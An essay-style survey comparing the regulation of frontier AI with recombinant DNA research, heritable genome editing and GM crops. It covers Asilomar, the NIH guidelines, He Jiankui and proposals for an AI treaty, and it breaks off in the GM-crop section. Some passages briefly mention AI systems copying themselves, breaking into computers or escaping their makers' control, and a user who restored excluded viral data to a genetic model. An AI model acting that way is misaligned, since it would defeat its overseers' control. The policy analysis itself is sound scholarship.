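# Regulation of advanced AI compared with genetic engineering and climate policy

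## The claim that advanced AI is unregulated, and how to test it

Regulation of advanced AI consists of the laws, guidelines and international agreements that govern how companies build and release the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Writers often compare it with the regulation of genetic engineering and climate change, which governments brought under research guidelines, statutes and treaties over several decades. The makers of advanced AI, known as frontier developers, worked for years under almost no rules specific to them. The size of this difference depends a good deal on what counts as a rule.

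Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the plainest version of the claim. He told a technology festival in London in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*). This was nearly true for frontier developers. A British sandwich shop has to register with the local council, follow hygiene rules and admit inspectors, who can close the kitchen. A company that trained a frontier model in Britain or the United States that month faced no equivalent. The US government had published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the British government had published proposals. The exceptions were that China already had rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), as Russell pointed out, and that ordinary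 law applied to AI companies as it does to any other business. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier developers now place duties on these companies specifically, so anyone who repeats the comparison in late 2026 ought to say which duty is still missing.

### Terms

A binding rule is a duty that a court or public authority can enforce. Soft law means principles, codes and pledges that carry no legal penalty, such as the safety rules that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta accepted from the White House in the summer of 2023. Russell wanted blunt binding rules, which he called red lines. Governments would ban AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other people's computers. If a system did either, it would come off the market at once and its developer would pay a tenth of its annual revenue.

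A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity. More than 1,000 technology figures had asked for a six-month moratorium on AI development earlier in 2023. Pre-market approval means that an authority must give permission before a product goes on sale, as with new medicines. The sandwich comparison understates this demand, since sandwiches do not need such approval. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm.

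The philosopher James Moor used the phrase "policy vacuum" in his 1985 paper *What Is Computer Ethics?* to describe what he saw as the typical ethical problem with computers. Computers give people new options, and often either no policy exists for those options or the existing policies seem inadequate. Much confusion about AI comes from treating these two conditions as the same. Here, a "regulatory gap" means a serious risk that existing rules do not cover, or cover without the power to prevent it. A "policy vacuum" is the strong form of a gap, in which no rule addresses the risk at all. Evidence for a gap is easy to find in almost any field, but a vacuum is much harder to show because a single applicable rule disproves it.

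Moor added that a "conceptual vacuum" often accompanies the missing policy. For example, before a legislature can protect a computer program, it has to decide whether the program is the expression of an idea, which copyright would cover, or a process, which a patent would cover. A trained AI model raises a similar question, since it could be treated as a product, a service or a piece of published research, and different law would apply in each case. Moor also gave an example that existing law and concepts already cover. A burglar who steals office computers has committed ordinary burglary. By the same reasoning, a swindler who writes his letters with a chatbot has committed fraud.

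David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard explanation for why such gaps last in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested, habits have formed, and change is hard. Speakers at Russell's festival described both sides of this dilemma. David van Weel, a NATO official, thought governments were too slow but warned that a rule based on the AI of 2023 would be obsolete within two years. Roeland Decorte, who runs an AI start-up, told Taylor that once a corporation has scaled up a technology, regulation comes too late.

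### Wilson's case for a treaty

The fullest early version of the complaint is a law-review article by Grant Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), treats AI together with bioengineering and nanotechnology. The argument runs roughly as follows:

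1. Some emerging technologies could cause a global catastrophe, or even human extinction.
2. International law has become an important means of regulating other global risks, such as climate change and biodiversity loss.
3. No treaty deals with AI or nanotechnology, and the treaties that touch on bioengineering do too little about its catastrophic risks.
4. Neither the courts nor the scientists' own safety assessments make up for this.
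5. A catastrophe that begins in one country can reach all the others, so rules in only some countries are not enough.
6. States should therefore conclude a treaty that obliges them to take precautions and gives a body of experts the authority to say which.

Step 1 depends on the threshold for a global catastrophe. On the scale Wilson borrowed, an event that killed 10,000 people would fall short, and one that killed ten million would qualify. He thought bioengineering had already reached that level of danger but AI had not. His chief example was the H5N1 bird flu virus, which scientists had altered in 2011 so that it spread among ferrets. He thought the danger from AI would come from a future machine that could improve its own design and might have a programming error or pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Wilson acknowledged that this part of his argument was a forecast.

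His evidence for step 4 is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Several people asked courts to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A United States appeals court ruled against two of them because they could not show a "credible threat of harm", and the European Court of Human Rights refused an injunction without giving reasons. Scientists at the laboratory that runs the collider wrote almost all the safety reports. Most physicists thought the fear was baseless, but the legal point does not depend on whether it was. A court that requires a concrete and likely injury will not hear a case about an improbable one, however large.

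The remedy depends on how a treaty words the precautionary principle, and Wilson distinguishes several forms. The 1992 climate convention uses a negative form, under which scientific uncertainty *should* not be a reason for delay. This removes an excuse without requiring anyone to act. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety treats the principle as an exception that lets a country restrict trade while the evidence is insufficient. The convention on trade in endangered species uses an affirmative form, under which states *shall* act in the interest of the species when in doubt. Wilson wanted the affirmative, obligatory form for emerging technologies. His body of experts would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. If they found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every state would have to restrict it, and its proponents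 would have to rebut the concern before continuing.

Wilson's scheme is weak where nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, which he concedes is often the case. He suggests that experts then identify steps against the worst outcome and that states take those steps where the costs are modest. One of his examples is a failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons, which might meet that condition. But the most worried critics of frontier AI ask for delay, and no developer regards delay as a modest cost. The proposal therefore does little to settle the dispute over delay, which is the case that matters most.

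Wilson's findings on bioengineering further complicate the contrast with AI. The Convention on Biological Diversity obliges its parties to regulate the risks of modified organisms, but it sets no laboratory standards and has no enforcement mechanism. Its Cartagena Protocol deals mainly with trade across borders. The Biological Weapons Convention exempts research for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors. The United States, with some of the most advanced laboratories in the world, belonged to neither of the first two. Wilson concluded that no international convention sufficiently regulated the risks. In the terms used above, international law left a regulatory gap around engineered organisms and a policy vacuum around AI. That difference is real, but smaller than the one between a regulated field and an unregulated one. The comparison also doesn't cover national law, which Wilson mostly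 left aside.

In a companion piece, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered which organisations might host such a treaty. They found that AI lay outside the mandates of both the World Health Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, and they leaned towards creating a new body. They also warned of treaty fatigue, since poorer states lack the staff to administer more agreements and some richer ones dislike international law. They thought an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe might create the political will for a treaty.

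### Later versions of the claim

By the end of 2021, several companies were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with general-purpose abilities at or above the human level. Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, was puzzled by governments' silence. He expected that somebody would take notice if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal. He considered three explanations, none of which fully satisfied him: that governments took the companies' talk for marketing, that governments were incompetent, or that general AI would arrive gradually and give no single company a decisive advantage.

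Haydn Belfield, who worked in the field, replied to Gooen that governments were already regulating and funding the AI of the day, and he expected them to turn to more powerful systems as those drew nearer. David Manheim pointed out that "the government" is many agencies, each with limited powers. The FBI can enforce only existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can write rules, and according to Manheim it was drafting some for particular uses of AI. So Gooen had mostly noticed a lack of attention to a stated aim. That is compatible with a fair amount of regulatory activity on other aspects of AI, so it is weaker evidence of a regulatory vacuum than it first appears.

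In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to act. They acknowledge that existing initiatives address consumer safety, cybersecurity, data protection and privacy, but object that none addresses human extinction. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty about the risk does not excuse inaction. They add that human rights law obliges states to protect life, so states must take regulatory steps against a possible existential threat before it materialises.

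If this argument is right, the lack of regulation is itself a breach of law. The difficulty is in the first stage. Wilson's survey cites a count of at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, and several treaty versions of it impose no obligations. The negative version in the climate convention could not support a duty to regulate AI, so the argument would rest mainly on the right to life. Even then, a general duty to mitigate would not specify whether a government should license developers, inspect them or only ask them for reports.

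The claim was still current in April 2026, in a different form. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, whose protocols came out of publicly funded research, and cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. Kim argues that a government outside the laboratories loses track of where the technology is going. Kim's proposed model is the regulation of genetically modified crops, where governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to demonstrate their safety. Wilson, however, found the law of bioengineering disappointing. Kim is considering the approval of crops for sale, while Wilson is considering the accidental release of a virus from a laboratory. Their assessments can differ because a field can have strong rules at one stage and hardly any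 at another.

### Objections

The most direct objection is that AI was never outside the law. Data-protection law applied to the personal data in a training set, consumer law to the claims a company made for its product, and liability law to the injuries the product caused. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervised medical devices whether or not they contained AI. "Unregulated" was therefore the wrong word for AI as a whole, and the sandwich remark is false if taken literally. The objection is much weaker against the claim about catastrophic risk, because general law is organised around particular harms and much of it operates after somebody has suffered one. Liability deters a company only up to the value of what the company owns, so it is a weak restraint when the harm could be many times greater. Anyone asking a US court for an injunction in advance would probably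 have to show a credible threat, the same requirement that defeated the collider suit in the appeals court there.

A second objection is that early rules would have aimed at the wrong target, which is the first horn of Collingridge's dilemma. Wilson's own article is fairly good evidence for this. As signs of progress in AI, he cited a robot that told jokes and adjusted its routine to the audience, cochlear implants, Google's self-driving car, and the machines that had won at chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He did not mention large language models, the technology behind today's frontier systems. A technical standard written around his list would have been useless by 2022. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, raised an economic version of this objection at the London festival. He said that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and that too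 many of them would leave the West dependent on China.

The reply is that some rules go out of date faster than others. A rule about a particular technique goes out of date quickly. A duty to tell an authority what one is building, to test it and to report accidents depends little on the technique, and it would also produce the knowledge whose absence makes early regulation so difficult. Wilson partly allowed for this, since he wanted a treaty flexible enough to cover new technologies as they appeared. Although the objection is a good reason to have avoided detailed technical rules in 2013, it does little to justify having had no reporting duty in 2022.

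The most developed objection is that AI does not need special treatment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is slow where errors have serious consequences. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but their use amounted to at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

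On this view, regulation should apply where people use the technology. Some already does, including the supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk uses. Regulators should respond to new dangers with new rules of the same kind, as they did when they curbed trading after automated trading contributed to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. Against catastrophes, the two recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society. A later defence of this view, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls restricting who may have powerful AI brittle, because it depends on a single chokepoint. It also concedes that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is awkward because the case against special rules for developers depends on somebody building the other defences.

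*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attacks the inference itself. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, is more sympathetic but notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The main question for regulation, which the history of electricity does not settle, seems to be whether a model can do serious damage before anyone deploys it. Rules about use in hospitals or banks would not help if a system caused harm during its developer's tests or if thieves copied it. If such events are impossible or trivial, rules about use may be enough.

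### An attempt to score the coverage

In 2026 an analyst scored 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act, international declarations and companies' own safety policies, on how fully each addressed 29 kinds of risk. A zero meant the risk was not mentioned, a one that it was mentioned, a two that there were specific provisions, and a three that those provisions were enforced, for example through audits or penalties. The average score across all 609 combinations was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight broader categories, 58 percent of the pairs of instrument and category counted as not addressed. Only 2 percent reached the top level, nearly all of them in the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. On the risk that a system escapes its makers' intentions or control, the AI Act scored 1.3 and the voluntary policy of Anthropic, a frontier developer, scored 2.3.

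These results fit the picture of a field with much soft law and few binding rules. The headline average is less reliable. If one statute scored 3 for a risk by covering it completely, with enforcement, and the other twenty instruments scored 0, the average for that risk would be 3 divided by 21, or 0.14. That would suggest near-total neglect even though a court could enforce the statute. The strongest rule that applies to a developer matters far more to it than the average across all the documents. The scores also rest on one person's reading of the texts. They measure what an instrument provides for on paper rather than what it achieves, and they leave out most of the general law behind the first objection above.

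### Five questions

A better test is to take one regulated party at a time and ask what the rule covers, at what stage it applies, what the party must do, who checks, and what follows a breach. A rule that fails on any of the last three may still look impressive in a list of instruments. For example, Wilson complained that the biodiversity convention covered modified organisms but that very little followed from this.

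The worked example is a company in California that trained a frontier model in 2022 and offered it to the public in America and Europe. The table separates the ordinary harms such a model might cause from the catastrophic ones, and includes Russell's sandwich shop for comparison.

| Question | Sandwich shop in Britain | Developer in 2022, ordinary harms | Developer in 2022, catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|---|
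| What does the rule cover? | Food for sale to the public | Personal data, misleading claims, injuries from products | No rule specific to the risk |
| At what stage? | Before opening and throughout trading | When the company handles data, and after release | None before the harm |
| What must the party do? | Register and follow hygiene rules | Handle data lawfully, describe the product honestly, pay for injuries | No duty to test the model for dangerous abilities or report the results |
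| Who checks? | Council inspectors | Data-protection and consumer agencies, courts | Only the company and whomever it invites |
| What follows a breach? | Fines, closure | Fines, orders, damages | Ordinary liability, once the harm has happened |

"Unregulated" overstates the case because the entries in the middle column are binding rules, though they vary by country and how well agencies enforced them is a separate question. The last column is very close to a policy vacuum. The EU AI Act was still a draft in 2022, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published that autumn, was soft law. The company might well have tested its model thoroughly before release, but it could also have skipped the tests or withheld a bad result without breaking any rule written for that danger.

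The stage at which a law applies matters as much as its subject. If a manufacturer had built the same model into a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration would have regulated the device and could have asked for evidence that it was safe for patients. But that authority came from the medical use, and it gave no one the power to inspect the training run or ask what else the model could do.

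## Moratoria on recombinant DNA and heritable genome editing

Biologists have twice called for a halt to part of their own research before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 they stopped some work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere seem to have observed the halt. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules for the whole field. From 2015 biologists also called for restraint in heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. In 2018 a researcher in China edited embryos despite these calls.

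### From one experiment to a worldwide halt

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group planned to join the virus's DNA to bacterial genes and, in one version of the experiment, to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that modified bacteria carrying tumour genes would escape and settle in people's intestines.

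There was some reason to doubt this. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and scientists who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 saw no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received it, though nobody had looked very thoroughly. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg asked his colleagues for their views and postponed the step involving *E. coli* in the autumn of 1971. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH when it issued its rules, so his history is an insider's account.

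Within two years, one laboratory's caution was no longer enough, because researchers had found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA. These ends join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. When Herbert Boyer of the University of California described this at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met for one day in April 1974 and published its advice in July.

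The committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so anyone who stopped work in July 1974 could expect a decision within months.

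This moratorium had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that all scientists observed it, including those who disagreed with it. The committee had kept its list short partly to make the halt acceptable. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson complained that the statement was pompous. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, thought it should go further and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments.

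### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 140 or 150 people attended, depending on the account. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, gives the total as 150, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg settled the invitation list himself.

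David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Agreement looked unlikely on the second day, when a working group presented detailed restrictions on experiments with plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared the proposals would harden into legislation. Anderson asked which members of the group had ever handled bacteria that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted it lifted without such restrictions.

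Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for "biological containment", which became the meeting's most influential idea. Scientists would weaken the bacteria and viruses they worked with so that any that escaped would die. Good laboratory practice and the weakened organisms would each guard against the failure of the other. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had a written design for a safer virus by morning.

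The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how courts might hold scientists liable if somebody fell ill and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Berg preferred to avoid votes on the last morning, but Brenner forced one on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone supported it. At noon the participants approved the whole statement, with four or five against. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique with Boyer, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

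### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH spent the next sixteen months writing permanent guidelines. Most of the critics who wrote to NIH about its July 1975 draft thought it too lax. The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to a notice in NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Fredrickson issued them on 23 June 1976 without waiting for the environmental review that would normally come first, because he thought dangerous organisms were more likely to escape if NIH delayed.

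*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the experiments that remained prohibited, including work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, the transfer of genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, and any deliberate release of a modified organism into the environment. NIH assigned every other experiment two grades, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

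The laboratory grades ran from P1 to P4. P1 required standard microbiological precautions. P2 and P3 added increasingly strict procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated, maximum-containment facility, and the country had few of these.

The grades for organisms ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually establish itself in a healthy gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain or the DNA carrier, then show in tests that no more than one in a hundred million of the inserted genes would survive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 also required tests in animals. The director of NIH had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system. By January 1977 he had certified a few at EK2 and none at EK3.

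Scientists first had to estimate the hazard and describe their precautions when applying for a grant. A biohazard committee at their university certified the facilities. The scientific panels that judged NIH grants then reviewed the estimate and could refer disagreements to the national advisory committee. The most severe penalty was the loss of funding. The guidelines were not law, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that agencies could enforce them against researchers who received federal money.

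NIH deliberately set the grades high at the start. It would lower them only on substantial new evidence, and it promised to review the guidelines at least once a year. This is a practical form of the precautionary principle, with an important added procedure for revising earlier decisions.

### One experiment under the rules

In late 1976, the obvious way to find a particular human gene was to cut up all the DNA from a tissue sample, put the fragments into *E. coli* and search through the resulting bacteria. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment. NIH regarded it as one of the most hazardous experiments it allowed, because human tissue might contain hidden viruses and human genes might have harmful effects in a human host. The containment NIH required depended on the starting material and how much the biologist already knew about it.

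| Version of the experiment | Containment required |
|---|---|
| 1976: all the DNA from adult human tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| 1976: all the DNA from embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain viruses | P3 with EK2 |
| 1976: one fragment, 99 percent pure, with evidence that it has no harmful genes | P3 with EK2 |
| 1976: bacteria already isolated, analysed and shown to be free of harmful genes | P2 with EK1 |
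| Today: most such experiments in K-12 | None under the guidelines; basic laboratory precautions recommended |

A biologist doing the experiment in the top row had to find space in a P4 facility because no EK3 system existed. Teaching laboratories now do the same experiment routinely.

NIH relaxed the rules for several reasons, including an argument from natural selection that its officials had already made in the 1976 impact statement. A bacterium that carries useless foreign genes should grow more slowly than its rivals. If it starts as 90 percent of a population and grows 10 percent more slowly, it falls to one in a million in roughly 200 generations, which is eight or nine days for bacteria that divide every hour. The argument fails for foreign genes that help the bacterium, such as those for antibiotic resistance, so it gave no reason to lift the prohibition involving resistance genes.

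Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, into an epidemic strain by accident. Biologists were also learning that bacteria express genes differently from animal cells, so an unaltered animal gene seldom works in them. NIH scientists tested the original fear fairly directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978 and for some years afterwards revised them about every three months.

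### Private laboratories, Cambridge and Congress

When NIH released the guidelines, it announced that they governed its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had extended them to their own grantees. The guidelines did not bind laboratories that paid for their own research, so a drug company could still have done a prohibited experiment without breaking any federal rule written for recombinant DNA. This was a regulatory gap, in the sense used in the previous section, in the part of the field that was about to grow fastest.

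Companies apparently followed the guidelines anyway, and Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most universities because they had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. That may well be right, but no federal inspector was checking companies against the guidelines, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but some of its own biologists opposed the plan. The city council held public hearings that summer, imposed a local moratorium and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After hearing evidence for some months, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. In February 1977, the council put this recommendation into an ordinance that covered such research in the city regardless of who funded it. Lederberg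 had feared legislation, but the board of residents reached much the same conclusion as the molecular biologists had at Asilomar.

Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the guidelines to private industry nationwide, but none became law. Berg later said that interest in a federal ban faded when people saw the technique's commercial prospects. The new evidence on safety was also weakening the case for legislation then, so it is difficult to say which mattered more. Some states and towns passed their own rules, and many companies voluntarily submitted their projects to NIH for approval.

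### What Asilomar achieved

Grace separates the meeting's immediate aims from its ultimate one. The meeting achieved its immediate aims, since the scientists agreed on recommendations, NIH adopted them, and researchers mostly followed them. Its ultimate aim was to prevent accidents with dangerous new organisms, but it deserves little credit for this because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. Acting was not necessarily a mistake, since a small chance of an epidemic can justify a few months' delay.

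Grace thinks the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real, but that nobody can say how much. In her example, an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused a stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by about a month if it destroyed civilisation. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed.

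The clearest benefit of the recombinant DNA guidelines, which few people had aimed for, was that they forced many molecular biologists to learn basic laboratory safety. Many had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth. Learning basic safety was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

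*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) counts the guidelines as four decades of successful self-regulation. That seems a fair judgement of how the scientists behaved. As evidence about rules made before any harm, the episode shows only that a field can accept burdensome restrictions because of a hypothetical danger, and that the authority in charge can loosen them once the danger fails to appear. Critics of early AI rules worry that they would aim at the wrong target. NIH's rules did so to some extent, and the result was a few years of inconvenience rather than a lasting obstacle. Asilomar does not show whether such rules can contain a technology that really is dangerous.

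### Who made the decision, and about what

The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, objected that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. On the third day, the meeting received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

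Even the participants had limited control over the result. The organisers wrote the statement, allowed a vote only under pressure, and edited the text again afterwards. Cohen and Boyer later criticised the process. Henry Bourne, who has written a history of their work, suggests based on their accounts that some scientists were afraid to say what they thought. If so, the near-unanimous vote would be weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

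Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. In their view, a few days of discussion among experts can settle how to contain a bacterium, but not a moral dispute such as the one over stem cells. Berg also thought that having journalists there stopped the meeting from looking like a secret deal. Baskin and colleagues go further, praising the scientists for unprecedented openness towards other disciplines, the media and the public.

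This reply explains well how the participants managed to agree in four days, but it is less convincing as a defence of their right to decide. The people with the most technical knowledge also had the most to gain from resuming the research, and several of them noticed how this affected their judgement. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all remarked that scientists tended to see risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own worries if the experiment had been his. Wider consultation, through NIH's public hearing in February 1976 and the Cambridge review board, came only after the scientists had set the terms.

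AI researchers have since used the same venue, where they drew up the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and borrowed the idea of a temporary halt, which they called for in a 2023 open letter. Biologists returned in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting near the original site. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the participants spent the next three months drafting separate appeals rather than attempting a joint statement. Of these appeals, 27 gained the support of at least a tenth of attendees.

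The new agenda included much of what the organisers had left out in 1975. One appeal condemns biological weapons. Another deals with organisms released deliberately, such as the engineered bacteria that now supply nitrogen to crops on millions of acres of American farmland. Participants also discussed Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had put them back and posted the altered model online. The developers had no way to limit a copy that someone else already had, comparable to designing a weakened bacterium to die outside the laboratory.

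### He Jiankui and heritable editing

By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, which made it feasible to edit human embryos. In 2015 scientists including Berg and Baltimore called for restraint. Some wanted a moratorium until there was agreement on how to edit embryos safely and ethically. At the end of that year the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before there was such agreement.

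In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, calls this a failure of governance and notes that other researchers knew of the project and did not stop it. The experiment violated the regulations of China's health and science ministries, but those regulations carried no specific penalty. The local check was an ethics review, and Chinese investigators said that He had forged its approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

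The five questions give quite different answers for the two cases.

| Question | Recombinant DNA, United States, 1976 | Heritable editing, China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | Federally funded experiments | Pregnancies from edited embryos |
| At what stage? | Before the experiment | Before the pregnancy |
| What must the scientist do? | Avoid prohibited experiments and use the assigned containment for the rest | Not start such a pregnancy at all |
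| Who checks? | The university's biohazard committee, then NIH | An ethics committee |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of funding; no federal penalty for a privately funded laboratory | No specific penalty, but prosecution under general medical law |

China had the simpler and stricter rule, and it was in place before anyone was hurt, which is what critics of AI policy usually ask for. But a scientist who was willing to deceive one committee could still go ahead. The prison sentence came a year after the gene-edited girls were born, and no penalty could undo an edit that they may pass on to their own children. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

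The births led to a second call for a moratorium. In March 2019 Eric Lander and other scientists proposed that countries voluntarily refrain from approving any clinical use of heritable editing. This time many leading scientists objected that a moratorium was unnecessary and unhelpful. A 2020 report by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society and a 2021 report by the World Health Organization proposed ways of governing the technique but did not recommend a moratorium. Vermeer concedes that the 2020 report could be considered a moratorium in practice, because it stated that more research was necessary before any country met its criteria.

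This was difficult partly because safety was no longer the only question. In 1974, scientists disagreed about a risk that experiments could measure, and most wanted to resume work as soon as possible. Some opponents of heritable editing would object even if it were perfectly safe, so no laboratory result could end a moratorium based on their objections. This supports what Berg and Baltimore said about the limits of their method.

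Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with some policy on editing human embryos. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Britain forbids it by statute. The United States has no outright ban, but since the end of 2015 Congress has used its spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. This restriction lapses unless Congress renews it.

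Commercial interest has nevertheless revived. In 2025 the American start-ups Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced plans to research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. In May of that year three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. NIH could not control this work through its grants, as it did with recombinant DNA in 1976, because Congress already forbids federal funding of research that harms or destroys human embryos, and privately funded companies have no such grants to lose. The American prohibition also does not stop a company from offering the procedure in a country that has no law against it.

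## Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

The NIH guidelines at first prohibited the release of modified organisms, but crops have to be grown outdoors. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to run field trials, and governments had to decide who could permit them and on what grounds. American and European officials had access to the same experimental evidence but regulated the technology differently. American officials judged each plant by its characteristics and intended use under existing laws, while the Europeans wrote new laws for anything made by genetic engineering. By 2011 genetically modified (GM) varieties covered 94 percent of American soybean acreage, according to figures Wilson cites, while European farmers grew hardly any GM crops except one insect-resistant maize.

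### The American framework

In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework created no new agency and relied on existing statutes, which officials thought could protect health and the environment without holding back innovation. It divided responsibility among three agencies by type of product. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated organisms that might harm plants; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pesticides, including insecticides that plants make in their own tissues; and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food.

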